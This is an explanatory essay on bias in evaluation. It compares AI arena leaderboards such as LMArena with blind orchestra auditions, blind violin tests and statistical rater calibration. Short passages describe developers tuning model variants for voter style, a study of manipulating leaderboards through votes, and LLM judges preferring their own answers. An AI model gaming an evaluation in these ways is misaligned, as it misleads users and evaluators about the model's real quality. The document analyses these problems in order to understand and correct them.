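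New votes gradually reduce the inflation caused by luck. If a variant was chosen using 3,000 votes and then receives 3,000 more, pooling them all halves the inflation. Counting only the new votes would remove it entirely. The 36 points remain in either case, and LMArena considers them legitimate because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

However, a variant's "true" score measures only how much voters prefer it. If the variants differ mainly in length and cheerfulness, developers who test them privately learn which style voters like best, and new voters with the same tastes will prefer it too. New votes therefore correct for a lucky score but not for a bias that voters share.

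Singh and colleagues also argue that only a few favored companies knew they could test many variants, and they found no private models from academic labs. LMArena replies that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But LMArena acknowledges that large companies develop and submit more models, so an open rule can still favor them.

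### Learning from the voters

Tests on an arena also give developers data about what its users ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of all the data on Chatbot Arena and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7 percent.

To measure the value of such data, the researchers trained models on mixtures of equal size with different shares of arena data. Raising that share from zero to 70 percent increased the win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Gains on other tasks were limited, which suggests that the models learned what works on an arena more than they improved in general. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so it can't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

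A result from October 2026 partly answers this objection. Arena (2026) reports that training on 5 million of its users' votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit criteria, raised the image generator FLUX.2-dev to second place on Arena's live leaderboard. The result concerns images, and the votes were only part of the training, but it shows that a developer can use an arena's votes to help a model win more votes.

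Singh and colleagues recommended several changes, and Arena has adopted some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's current rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the developer, who can withdraw an unreleased model during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers can test multiple variants, with no stated number |
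| List every model removed from comparisons | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |
| Choose comparisons that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |

Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or prevent Arena from publishing the score. Since September 2025, if Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it has labeled the model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Readers can see from the label that the score may change, but not how many other variants the developer tried. Arena still gives developers conversations from tests of their unreleased models, so a company that tests more models can collect more data.

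### Dishonest and careless votes

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows in simulations that people who can infer which model wrote an anonymous answer can manipulate a leaderboard with their votes. The researchers told Chatbot Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with its staff on defenses. When the paper came out, the staff knew of no real attempts at manipulation.

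Chatbot Arena already blocked bots, limited how quickly people could use the site and looked for malicious users. It was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. In September 2025 it began discarding votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Since January 2026 it has more consistently excluded votes from conversations that reveal a model's identity.

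*RSI Arena* (2026) describes a smaller arena with stricter checks, in which people voted over four days online and at an AI conference in San Francisco. The organizers excluded their own votes and those of anyone who hadn't had time to read both answers, and 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77 percent) passed. In a second round, 1,319 of 1,444 votes passed, and voters answered 161 of 167 attention checks correctly.

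These checks make it more likely that each voter has read the answers, but they don't test whether the voter can judge them. *Search Arena* (2025) compared users' votes on answers based on web searches with the choices of three expert annotators. In a sample of 100, the experts agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

### Stage presence and style that users receive

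Musicians also prepare for what judges see. In Waddell and Williamon's experiment, viewers took more marks off for a mistake when the pianist looked frustrated afterward. A pianist who practices staying calm can therefore expect to lose fewer marks, although the wrong notes are just as audible. Few people would call this cheating, because composure may help the pianist recover and concert audiences will see it too.

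The experimental Maverick is different because the model people could download lacked the style that had won the votes. A closer musical parallel would be a pianist who wins a competition playing in one style and then gives every concert in another. Arena's rule that the tested and released models must be identical addresses this problem, but it still allows a developer to release a model tuned entirely for votes.

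Whether such a model misleads people depends on what they infer from its style. Someone who asks for encouragement before an exam and gets a warm reply has received what they wanted. Someone who asks about the dose of a medicine may take a confident tone and a neat table as signs that the answer is right. A reasonable test is whether the person would still choose the answer after learning whether it was correct. A concertgoer who enjoys a pianist's gestures would probably still enjoy them after hearing the audio alone, but few people would still want an attractive table after learning that the dose in it was wrong.

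### What users gain from style

Caoui's draft paper *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (2025) makes an economic case that style has real value. It uses arena votes to estimate how much users gained from the models that became available between July 2024 and July 2025. More intelligent models accounted for 61 percent of the gain for the average user and 71 percent for coding, but for practical guidance, tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44 to 47 percent.

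Voters liked complex language in answers about mathematics and coding but disliked it in most practical advice, which suggests that they weren't simply rewarding whatever looked impressive. Caoui also notes that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after releasing the more capable GPT-5 because many users preferred the older model's style.

The analysis treats each vote as a sign of what benefits the voter, so it counts a vote for a well-written answer with a serious error as a gain. It therefore shows that people value style when they vote, but it doesn't measure how often they would change their minds if they knew which answers were wrong.

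Arena's fact-checked ranking partly tests whether style misleads voters. Arena found that most top models' scores fall as factuality counts for more. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 drop heavily, while OpenAI's models hold steady or rise. We should expect some decline even if style misled nobody, because the leaders of one ranking usually do less well in another that is only weakly related to it. The differences between companies are more informative, although the factuality measure favors cautious models.

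A model's rank is also a poor guide to whether a particular answer is correct. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used a language model to score arena answers for accuracy. More capable models gave more accurate answers on average, but accuracy varied mostly between answers from the same model. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) notes that Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, presents its ranking as a measure of preference rather than of accuracy or technical ability.

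Llama 4 Maverick had mixed results on tests with known answers. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on an index of seven tests, four points behind the best of the 16 models compared. But in a test on stories of about 120,000 tokens, Maverick was right only 28.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A user could not have learned both results from Maverick's LMArena rank, whether it was second or 32nd.

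Presentation can also distort scores on tests with known answers. Artificial Analysis originally penalized Scout, a smaller Llama 4 model, for writing multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". After Artificial Analysis began accepting that form, Scout's score rose from 36 to 43.

For questions with a checkable answer, a leaderboard could check correctness first and use votes only when both answers are correct. Suppose voters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 75 percent of the time when the two have the same style. If the wrong answer has a style advantage worth 0.4 in the Bradley-Terry formula, they will choose the correct one only 67 percent of the time. Checking first would prevent those extra errors while still letting voters reward the clearer of two correct explanations. Requests without a checkable answer, such as a poem or a birthday message, would still depend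 on votes alone.

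## What hiding identity fixes and what it leaves

A cue can't influence judges who never see or hear it. The Boston Symphony Orchestra began holding preliminary auditions behind a screen in 1952, and most other major American orchestras followed between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. Some also roll out a carpet so that footsteps don't reveal a candidate's sex. AI leaderboards similarly withhold the models' names until after the vote. How much this helps depends on what judges can still guess, and on whether the hidden information would have been useful to them.

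### The same musicians with and without a screen

The best-known evidence on screens comes from *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000), a study of audition records from eight major American orchestras, dating from the late 1950s to 1995. The records cover 7,065 musicians and 588 audition rounds. Many musicians appear more than once, so there are 14,121 "person-rounds", each being one musician's result in one round.

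The screen may have changed who auditioned, which could make it look worse for women than it was. In preliminary rounds that led straight to a final, women's success rate was 4.8 percentage points below men's with a screen and 1.2 points above men's without one. Suppose ten strong women audition without a screen and three advance. When the orchestra adds a screen, the same ten return and four advance, but ten weaker women also audition and one of them advances. Women's success rate falls from 30 to 25 percent, although the screen helped the strong players and harmed nobody.

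Goldin and Rouse suspected that something like this had happened, though they could not confirm it. Their solution was to compare each musician with the same musician on another occasion, using a method called individual fixed effects:

chance of advancing = musician's own level + g × screen + d × (screen and female) + other factors

Each musician's own level is a number that accounts for everything about their playing that stays the same between auditions. The screen's effect on men is g, and its additional effect on women is d, so a positive d means the screen helps women relative to men.

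Only musicians who played the same kind of round both with and without a screen help to estimate g and d. In preliminary rounds with no semifinal to follow, women in this group advanced 28.6 percent of the time with a screen and 19.3 percent without. Men advanced 20.2 percent of the time with a screen and 22.5 percent without. The regression, which also accounts for the year, the instrument and other factors, gives these values of d:

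| Round | Additional effect on women, in points | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval | Person-rounds from musicians heard both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | +11.1 | 6.7 | −2 to 24 | 639 |
| Preliminary before a semifinal | −2.5 | 25.1 | −52 to 47 | 55 |
| Semifinal | −23.5 | 13.3 | −50 to 3 | 223 |
| Final | +33.1 | 18.1 | −2 to 69 | 67 |

The last column adds up to 984, so the comparison depends on about 7 percent of the 14,121 person-rounds. The final is the most extreme case, because its estimate of 33 points comes from only eight wins among musicians heard both ways. Women won 4 of 17 attempts with a screen and 2 of 23 without, while men won none of 12 with a screen and 2 of 15 without.

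The semifinal result is in the opposite direction and is about as large relative to its standard error as the two results in the screen's favor. Goldin and Rouse found that it held across periods, instruments and orchestras. They suggest that committees may have wanted more women in the final and advanced those they were confident about, which they could do only when they could see who was playing.

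Fixed effects don't remove differences that change over time, such as a player's improvement between auditions, although Goldin and Rouse tried to account for experience. In the preliminary rounds, only one orchestra supplied the auditions without a screen, so that orchestra's tastes could be mistaken for an effect of the screen. When Goldin and Rouse combined all rounds from three orchestras that had changed their policy, and also compared each orchestra with itself, the additional effect on women fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 3.9.

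Completely blind auditions raised women's chances of winning the job by an estimated 1.1 percentage points relative to men's, with a standard error of 1.3. That is large relative to the baseline, since women who auditioned both ways won only 1.7 percent of the auditions that were not completely blind. But the 95 percent interval runs from about −1.4 to 3.6 points, so the data are compatible with a screen that nearly eliminates a woman's chances and with one that triples them.

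Goldin and Rouse also examined 1,128 musicians who joined eleven orchestras between 1970 and 1996. Blind auditions were associated with an increase of 7.5 percentage points in the chance that a new member was a woman, but this result was also not statistically significant. Taken at face value, the increase would explain 30 percent of the rise in women's share of new hires from 10 to 35 percent.

### The 50 percent figure and its critics

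Most people who cite the study repeat one claim from its conclusion, that a screen raises a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds "by 50 percent". In a Japan Times column (2019), Faye Flam reports Goldin's explanation that the figure comes from people who auditioned both with and without a screen. The figure roughly matches the rates above, since 28.6 is 48 percent more than 19.3.

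Goldin and Rouse called this effect and the one in the final round statistically significant, although the intervals in the table all include zero. They tested whether a woman's own chances changed (g + d) rather than whether they changed relative to a man's (d alone). They also counted a p-value of 0.063 as significant, which many researchers would not.

*Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, an essay by the scientist Pallesen, argues that Goldin and Rouse's study offers no statistically significant evidence for the screen. The study's main analysis contains at least eight tests, and the smallest p-value is 0.042. With that many tests, chance alone will often produce a value below 0.05. A standard correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which gives about 0.33. That correction is too strict here, because the eight tests cover only four questions, each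 tested with and without extra controls. But multiplying by four still gives 0.17, which is well above 0.05.

The statistician Andrew Gelman made a related criticism, quoted in Hot Air (2019). He found the data "too noisy to form any strong conclusions" and objected to Goldin and Rouse calling their estimates "economically significant". A small, noisy sample can easily produce large estimates, so their size doesn't make up for the uncertainty. In a passage quoted in Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra*, Gelman doesn't blame the two economists, who were writing when researchers understood such errors less well.

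Goldin and Rouse had admitted most of this. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that some estimates are not statistically significant and that one persistent result goes the other way, but they appeal to the weight of the evidence as a whole. Graph Paper Diaries' *From the Archives* (2019) points out that the criticisms come from the study itself, not from a failed replication or a finding of fraud, and that people who cited the study had overlooked its caveats.

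Flam adds, correctly, that noisy data don't show that screens have no effect, but the effect remains unproven. Other changes were clearly helping women. The Cleveland Orchestra had no blind rounds, yet its share of women also rose greatly. Boston had used a screen since 1952, but its share of women did not begin to climb steeply until around 1970.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Flam reports that when reviewers began judging anonymous proposals for time on the Hubble Space Telescope, women's proposals succeeded more often than men's for the first time in the 18 years on record. More time also went to researchers from lesser-known institutions. Reason reports on a large Australian trial in which more than 2,000 public-service managers chose candidates from résumés. Hiding the applicants' sex made the managers less likely to shortlist women. Many of them had apparently been giving women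 a slight preference.

The Australian result resembles Goldin and Rouse's explanation for the semifinals. Hiding a person's sex removes any preference judges have for men or women, so it should help women where judges are biased against them and hurt them where judges are trying to correct an imbalance. A screen can therefore be fair even if it doesn't increase the number of women. According to Flam, its original purpose was to stop conductors from choosing their own students and favorites.

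### Old violins behind a screen

Many players believe that violins by Antonio Stradivari and other old Italian makers have qualities that new ones lack. The acoustics researcher Claudia Fritz, the violin maker Joseph Curtin and their colleagues tested this in three rounds of experiments on which violins experts prefer when they don't know the maker.

Researchers began at a violin competition in Indianapolis. The Strad reports that 21 violinists, most of them experienced professionals, compared three new violins with two Stradivaris and a Guarneri, and that the favorite was one of the new ones. National Geographic's *Violinists can't tell the difference between Stradivarius violins and new ones* (2012) reports that one player who picked a new violin to take home was asked where it came from and said he hoped it was an old Italian.

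The next test, *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins*, gave players more time and more instruments. Ten renowned soloists each spent two 75-minute sessions with twelve violins, first in a rehearsal room and then in a concert hall. Six of the ten chose a new violin for an imaginary concert tour. That is hardly a clear majority, but most soloists should have chosen an old violin if the old ones were plainly better. The soloists did no better than chance when they guessed which violins were old.

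Some critics had objected that listeners should judge a violin's sound, as Curtin and Fritz recount in *Response to criticisms of Preferences among old and new violins*. So in *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins*, Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2017) tested audiences of 55 people near Paris and 82 in New York. They paired each of three new violins with each of three Stradivaris. For each pair, soloists played a short excerpt on one violin, then on the other, and then repeated both. The soloists wore darkened welders' goggles and played behind a screen that let the sound through.

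Listeners in both cities thought the new violins projected better, meaning their sound carried better into the hall. The New York audience also preferred them. In Paris, 39 listeners guessed whether each of seven soloists was playing an old or a new violin, and only 122 of their 273 guesses (44.7 percent) were right.

These experiments had no condition in which people knew the makers' names, so they don't measure how much the name "Stradivari" adds to a rating. They show that the old violins' expected superiority did not appear when nobody knew which violin was which. Even this result comes from only a few instruments. In New York, the researchers chose the three new violins in blind tests from 15 that makers had submitted, but two of the three Stradivaris were the only others they could borrow. Comparing the best of one group with whatever is available from another favors the first group,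 as happens when an AI company submits the best of many variants.

*Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* raises a different objection. Listeners preferred Stradivaris in blind tests with recordings, where they could switch freely between violins. Live listeners have to remember one violin while they hear the next, and the violins may differ in loudness. Loudness would be a superficial cue if listeners were judging beauty of tone, but a soloist who has to be heard over an orchestra needs it. Hiding the maker's name doesn't settle whether listeners should judge tone or volume.

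### What a screen throws away

A screen hides useful facts, such as a candidate's previous jobs, along with misleading ones. Economists have used game theory to study when an employer should give up this information, and the answer depends partly on how candidates respond.

In the game, an orchestra first announces whether its audition will be open or blind. A candidate then decides whether to enter and how hard to prepare. Finally, the orchestra hears the performance and either hires the candidate or engages a substitute. In an open audition, it also knows the candidate's ability and sex. The value it places on the candidate is:

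value = performance + ability − bias

The bias applies only to women. Suppose that performance and ability each count as 1 (low) or 2 (high), and the bias is 1.5. The substitute's value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.5 to 4, and the orchestra takes whoever it values more. The job pays 2.25. For a highly able player, careful preparation costs 1 and light preparation costs 0.25. A highly able woman then faces these choices:

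| Audition | Chance of the job with careful preparation | Payoff | Chance with light preparation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 57% | 0.29 | 29% | 0.39 |
| Blind | 79% | 0.77 | 21% | 0.23 |

In the open audition, she does better to prepare lightly. The orchestra already knows her ability, so careful preparation raises her chances by only 29 points, which isn't worth the extra effort. Behind a screen, her playing is the orchestra's only evidence of her ability, so careful preparation raises her chances by 57 points. The orchestra also can't tell whether she is a woman. It assumes half the players are, so it subtracts only half the bias.

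A less able player has to spend twice as much on preparation and would lose money either way behind the screen, so that player doesn't audition. A strongly biased orchestra can therefore get better auditions, even by its own standards, if it commits to using a screen.

When there is little or no bias, though, the same model predicts that weaker players will also prepare hard for a blind audition, and the orchestra can't distinguish them from the abler ones. Luck makes this problem worse, because a good performance then reveals less about the player and a résumé would reveal more. The model also suggests that if women prepare harder when they know there will be a screen, Goldin and Rouse's estimates include the effect of that extra effort as well as any change in the committee's judgment.

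Other critics believe that auditions leave out too much. In July 2020, Anthony Tommasini of *The New York Times* called for an end to blind auditions so that orchestras could consider race and gender. *Eyes Wide Shut*, an orchestral violinist's essay published by New Music USA, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that she rejects the assumption that only sound matters. Orchestras hire people for decades without an interview or references and, as a result, she has seen brilliant players who can't stand each other. She would add a trial lesson with a child, public speaking and a chamber concert to the audition.

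The same violinist thinks she once got a job because she played behind a screen. A concertmaster who had coached her before the audition hadn't taken her very seriously, but called her a "great artist" after she played for him unseen. She still wants blind listening as part of the process. Her proposal can work with a screen if the committee judges the playing first and considers the other qualities afterward. That order would not satisfy Tommasini if few of the musicians he wants orchestras to consider get past the blind rounds.

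### Hiding a model's name

A developer may want to hide three things from people who compare AI answers: the name of the model, the order of the answers and their style. Each needs its own method, and each method leaves something behind:

| Cue | How to hide it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A musician's sex and appearance | A screen, sometimes with a carpet | A cough, a rare distinctive way of playing, and any rounds without a screen |
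| A model's name | Anonymous voting | Habits of style that identify the model |
| The order of two answers | Random order, which makes the effects average out | An effect on individual votes |
| The style of an answer | Rewriting all answers in one style | Differences in content, and the rewriter's own habits |

Anonymous voting removes the prestige label, but it works only if voters can't recognize the model. Goldin and Rouse argue that a screen hides the identity of nearly every candidate in an orchestra audition, because candidates play short, prescribed excerpts that leave little room for individuality. Musicians told them that committee members who try to guess a player's identity are usually wrong. Reviewers of academic papers, by contrast, can often identify an anonymous author from the writing style, methods and citations.

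An AI answer is more like the academic paper. Its wording, layout and examples can identify the model to frequent users, who have seen hundreds of its answers. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), asked professionals to compare AI work with human work on tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers removed model names from the files but warn that the experts may still have recognized some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The researchers left these habits in place because they did not want to alter the work under review.

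Software can recognize models from much subtler signs. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes classifiers trained to tell which model wrote a text. The classifiers were about as accurate after another model paraphrased or translated the texts. When it summarized them instead, accuracy fell by more than 38 percentage points but stayed well above chance, so a model can be identified partly by the content of its text. Human voters are surely less sensitive than a trained classifier, and this result doesn't show how often they recognize a model.

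Signatures also change. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counts em dashes in texts from models told to avoid them. GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 used 5.4, while the newer GPT-5.4 used 0.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used none. A voter who takes an em dash as a sign of OpenAI's models may now attribute a text to the wrong company.

The damage depends on how many voters recognize a model and how much they care. Suppose that a famous name adds 0.4 to the difference in Bradley-Terry scores, enough to turn an even contest into a 60 percent win rate. If 30 percent of voters recognize the model from its style and the rest have no idea, it wins:

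0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 50% = 53%

Anonymity has removed most of the advantage in this example, but the remaining 3 points favor the same model in every comparison, so more votes won't remove them. Position effects, by contrast, even out when the order is random. Wrong guesses about identity matter less when they are spread across many models than when voters keep mistaking one model for a famous rival.

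An arena could measure how often voters recognize models by asking some of them, after they vote and before they see the names, to guess which model wrote each answer. If their guesses are no better than chance, recognition is unlikely to be a serious problem. If many are right, the arena could check whether voters who recognize a model favor it more than those who don't. Even if they do, they may be regular users who already liked its answers.

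Some researchers rely on instructions to keep LLM judges from considering identity. In *WorkFactory* (2026), the prompt tells the judge never to infer a model's identity from style, filenames or self-description, and never to favor an answer because of its position. Like asking an audition committee to close its eyes, this may help, but the information is still there. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) goes further by masking identities, extracting the content of each file in a standard way and balancing the order of the answers. Any two of its three LLM judges gave the same verdict 72 to 77 percent of the time. One of the three agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 cases about whether the AI's work was at least as good as a professional's. These figures don't show how much the masking contributed to the agreement.

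### Rewriting answers in one style

Controlling for style in a regression adjusts the votes after people have seen the original answers. Rewriting the answers before people see them could prevent style from influencing the votes at all, and would also make models harder to recognize.

The most careful attempt to hide identity involved research ideas rather than chatbot answers. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 language-technology researchers with ideas from an AI system. People and the AI worked on the same topics and filled in the same template. A language model then rewrote every idea in one style, and a member of the study team checked by hand that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

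With the style and source hidden, 79 expert reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones. The difference is therefore unlikely to come from polished prose or from reviewers' opinions of AI. But the reviewers saw only rewritten versions, so the experiment can't show how much the rewriting changed their ratings.

It also didn't make the reviewers good at predicting which ideas would work. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas assigned to them at random. When reviewers rated the completed projects, scores for the AI ideas had fallen significantly more than those for the human ideas on every measure, and on many measures the human ideas now scored higher. Something about the AI ideas had made them look better on paper than they proved to be in practice, and a common writing style had not removed it.

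An experiment with LLM judges does compare ratings before and after rewriting. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines self-preference, the tendency of a language model to favor its own answers. The researchers had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style. The scores below measure self-preference, and higher scores mean a stronger bias:

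| Judge | Style of the rewritten answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Self-preference fell by 30 to 61 percent in these examples, so a considerable part of it seems to come from style. The researchers suggest that the rest may come from content. Traces of the original style could also have survived the rewriting, as they did in the paraphrased texts that classifiers could still identify. The experiment tested only language models, so it is unknown whether human raters would change as much.

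A model that rewrites answers also adds its own style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured how much three language models changed 13 features of people's personal stories. On average, the models shifted these features by 1.11 standard deviations when asked to improve a story and by 1.16 when asked only to rewrite it. Explicit instructions to keep the author's voice reduced the shift to 0.76, about two-thirds of what it was without them. Rewriting may also affect some models' answers more than others. If one model already writes much like the rewriter, its answers will change little, while another model's answers will lose more of their original wording and possibly some of their meaning.

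Style and content are hard to separate, even for a careful human editor. "The dose is probably 5 milligrams" and "The dose is 5 milligrams" differ by one word but make different claims. If a rewriter removes "probably" to make two answers sound alike, a rater can no longer reward the answer that acknowledged uncertainty. Rewriting two poems in the same form may leave raters with nothing to compare. For Lambert's goldfish poems, it would remove the difference between neat couplets and looser verse that raters were supposed to judge.

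Presentation can also be part of the task. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 lost comparisons mainly because of formatting errors, such as black squares in PDF files. Someone who ordered a slide presentation would want raters to notice such errors. A rewritten version would be more useful for judging whether the analysis behind the slides is correct.

A developer could measure the effect of rewriting by showing three versions of the same pairs of answers to different groups of raters. The first group would see the original answers, the second would see both answers rewritten in a common style, and the third would see each answer rewritten with instructions to keep its own style. If the third group's choices differ from the first group's, the rewriting itself has changed something raters care about. If the second group's choices differ from the third's, the common style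 is the more likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because a rewriter told to keep an answer's style will keep only some of it.

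## What rater calibration can and cannot correct

A screen or a rewritten answer can't remove every cue, but organizers can still try to correct the judges by training them on examples, adjusting for harsh or lenient marking, or dropping those whose verdicts look unreliable. These methods work well on errors that differ from judge to judge, but much less well on errors that all the judges share.

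### How well music judges agree

In the first stage of the 1960 Chopin Competition, 28 jurors marked 77 pianists on a polonaise, using a scale from 0 to 25. Manturzewska reports in *The reliability of evaluation musical performance by music experts* that the average correlation between two jurors' marks was 0.60, where 1 would mean that they agreed perfectly about the pianists' relative merits. The pianist in fourth place received marks from 14 to 25, and the one in 72nd place from 1 to 16. Jurors also had very different standards. One gave the 77 pianists an average of 10 points, and another gave them an average of 21. A mark of 15 meant eighth place on one juror's list and 65th on another's.

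Manturzewska squares the correlation between jurors' marks, which is about 0.6, and concludes that shared criteria explain only about a third of the variation in marks. But the squared correlation measures how well one juror's marks predict another's. If each mark combines a shared judgment with an independent personal error, the correlation itself gives the shared part, about 60 percent of the variation.

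An average of many such marks can be very consistent. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k judges when the correlation between any two is r:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 28 jurors and a correlation of 0.60, the formula gives 0.98. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and language models grade legal answers, describes a similar pattern in a 1968 study of law professors. When 17 professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, the reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17, which is the figure the formula predicts.

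The formula assumes that the jurors' errors are independent, but in 1960 they probably weren't. Manturzewska found that the jurors fell into six groups, partly along national lines, and that jurors within a group gave similar marks. She suspected that personality and different schools of piano playing also contributed. A reliability of 0.98 therefore suggests that a second jury of the same kind would rank the pianists almost identically, but a jury from other traditions might not.

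Percentages of agreement can be misleading when most performers get the same rating. *Analysis of the ratings and interrater reliability at high school choral festivals* found that 41 of 58 panels in Indiana had an average agreement above 70 percent. But 77 percent of choirs received a Gold rating and 22 percent a Silver, so two judges who assigned ratings at random in those proportions would agree about 64 percent of the time. The correlations between judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.94.

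Competition records can't show whether jurors agree with their own earlier marks, because each performance happens only once. Manturzewska played seven recordings, two of them repeats, to 10 experts and 60 piano professors, but her English paper reports only the jury's marks. Parncutt describes a six-factor scale for clarinet playing, with factors such as intonation and tone, that makes judges more consistent with themselves and with each other. Evidence is mixed on whether better musicians are more consistent judges, and Morijiri and Welch (2022), in *Decisions on the quality of piano performance*, cite several experiments on each side.

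### How the rule for combining marks matters

A harsh juror doesn't change the ranking if every juror marks every pianist, because every pianist loses the same number of points. The harshness matters when marks are missing. In Warsaw, jurors don't mark their own students. If one of 17 jurors marks 4 points lower than the rest, the average falls by 0.24 points for every pianist except that juror's students. The competition's limit on outlying marks reduces the students' advantage to about 0.19 points in the first round.

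If the juror with an average of 21 had marked under the 2025 rules, many of those marks would have been more than 3 points above the jury's mean. The secretary would have lowered them to the limit, which would have erased the juror's opinion about which of those pianists was better.

The winner can also depend on whether a competition averages marks or counts preferences. Suppose three jurors give pianist A marks of 20, 20 and 10, and pianist B marks of 19, 19 and 18. B has the higher average, 18.7 against 16.7, but two of the three jurors prefer A. Neither rule is biased, but only averaging takes into account how strongly a juror objects. *Queen Elisabeth Competition* (Courtin, Gohard and Laruelle, 2025) examines how far that competition's outcomes depend on the jurors' evaluations and how far on the rule that combines them.

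Converting each juror's marks to ranks removes differences in standards, but Manturzewska found that this reduced the spread of individual marks only from 80 to 75 percent of the scale, so most of the disagreement in 1960 was about which pianists were better.

### Separating a judge's severity from a player's level

Many-facet Rasch measurement is a more flexible way to adjust for severity, and it works even when judges hear different players. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, give the formula, here with words instead of symbols:

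ln(chance of mark k / chance of mark k − 1) = level − difficulty − severity − threshold

Each player has a level, each item being marked (such as intonation) has a difficulty, and each judge has a severity. The threshold is how hard it is to get from mark k − 1 to mark k. All four are in logits, the same units as Bradley-Terry scores.

Take the simplest case, in which a judge either passes or rejects a player, and set the difficulty and threshold to 0. The chance of a pass is then sigmoid(level − severity):

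| Player | Harsh judge (severity 1) | Lenient judge (severity −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger (level 1) | 50% | 88% |
| Weaker (level 0.5) | 38% | 82% |

If a harsh judge rates the stronger player and a lenient judge rates the weaker one, the weaker player has the better chance of a high rating. But when both judges hear the same players, their ratings differ by the same 2 logits for each player, so the model can estimate that difference and subtract it.

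Without any overlap between panels, the model can't separate the effect of a harsh judge from that of a weak group of players. Researchers tested this with a high school band audition in which 13 certified adjudicators had marked all 30 trumpet and trombone players. They removed some of the marks to imitate an audition with three separate panels, then compared the results with other arrangements, such as having every judge mark the same three players. Conclusions about individual players differed noticeably between arrangements, which matters when only ten of the 30 can get a seat. One remedy for separate panels is to assume that all panels are equally severe on average, but the marks can't confirm that assumption.

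The audition used a 30-item rubric by Wesolowski and colleagues, and 11 items were visual. An adjudicator who marks those items accurately is following the rubric. But if the aim is to judge sound alone, adjusting for severity won't remove the influence of the visual items.

Niu and colleagues applied the model to safety ratings of AI conversations, using a random sample of five raters and 100 conversations from a public dataset called DICES. The raters had answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to questions about harms such as misinformation. In this model, a severe rater is one who tends to give lower answers. Here a higher answer meant more harm, so the most severe rater reported the least harm. The most and least severe raters were 2.49 logits apart. Where a rater of average severity would be equally likely to give either of two neighboring answers, the least severe would give the higher one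 70 percent of the time and the most severe 16 percent.

Each of the five raters was internally consistent, but pairs of raters gave the same answer only 28 to 63 percent of the time. The six safety questions also didn't measure a single quality, so one severity figure per rater is a simplification. For example, a rater may be strict about political bias and relaxed about misinformation.

### A bias that every judge shares

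A slightly different formula shows what adjusting for severity leaves behind. Suppose that each score has four parts:

score = quality + b × cue − severity + noise

Here b is the weight that all the judges give to a superficial cue, such as stage presence or the length of an answer. Averaging over many judges makes the noise shrink towards zero. Subtracting each judge's severity removes that part too. The difference between two performers is then:

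difference in average score = difference in quality + b × difference in cue

The weight b is the same as it was for a single judge. A Rasch analysis can't separate the cue's effect from quality either, because the model has only one number for each performer's level, and that number includes both. The model also measures each judge's severity relative to the other judges, so it can't detect that a whole panel is too harsh.

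A shared bias can even make judges look more reliable. Suppose that quality, the cue's effect and the noise are unrelated and vary equally. The correlations are then:

| | Judges ignore the cue | Judges share the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Between two judges | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Between one judge's scores and quality | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Between the average of 17 judges and quality | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Between the average of 1,000 judges and quality | 1.00 | 0.71 |

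Judges who share a bias toward a superficial cue agree with each other more closely because they respond to both quality and the cue. But even a thousand of them together track quality no better than a single judge who ignores the cue. If judges give the cue different weights, averaging their scores still leaves the cue with its average weight. A more varied panel helps if some of its members dislike the cue that others overvalue.

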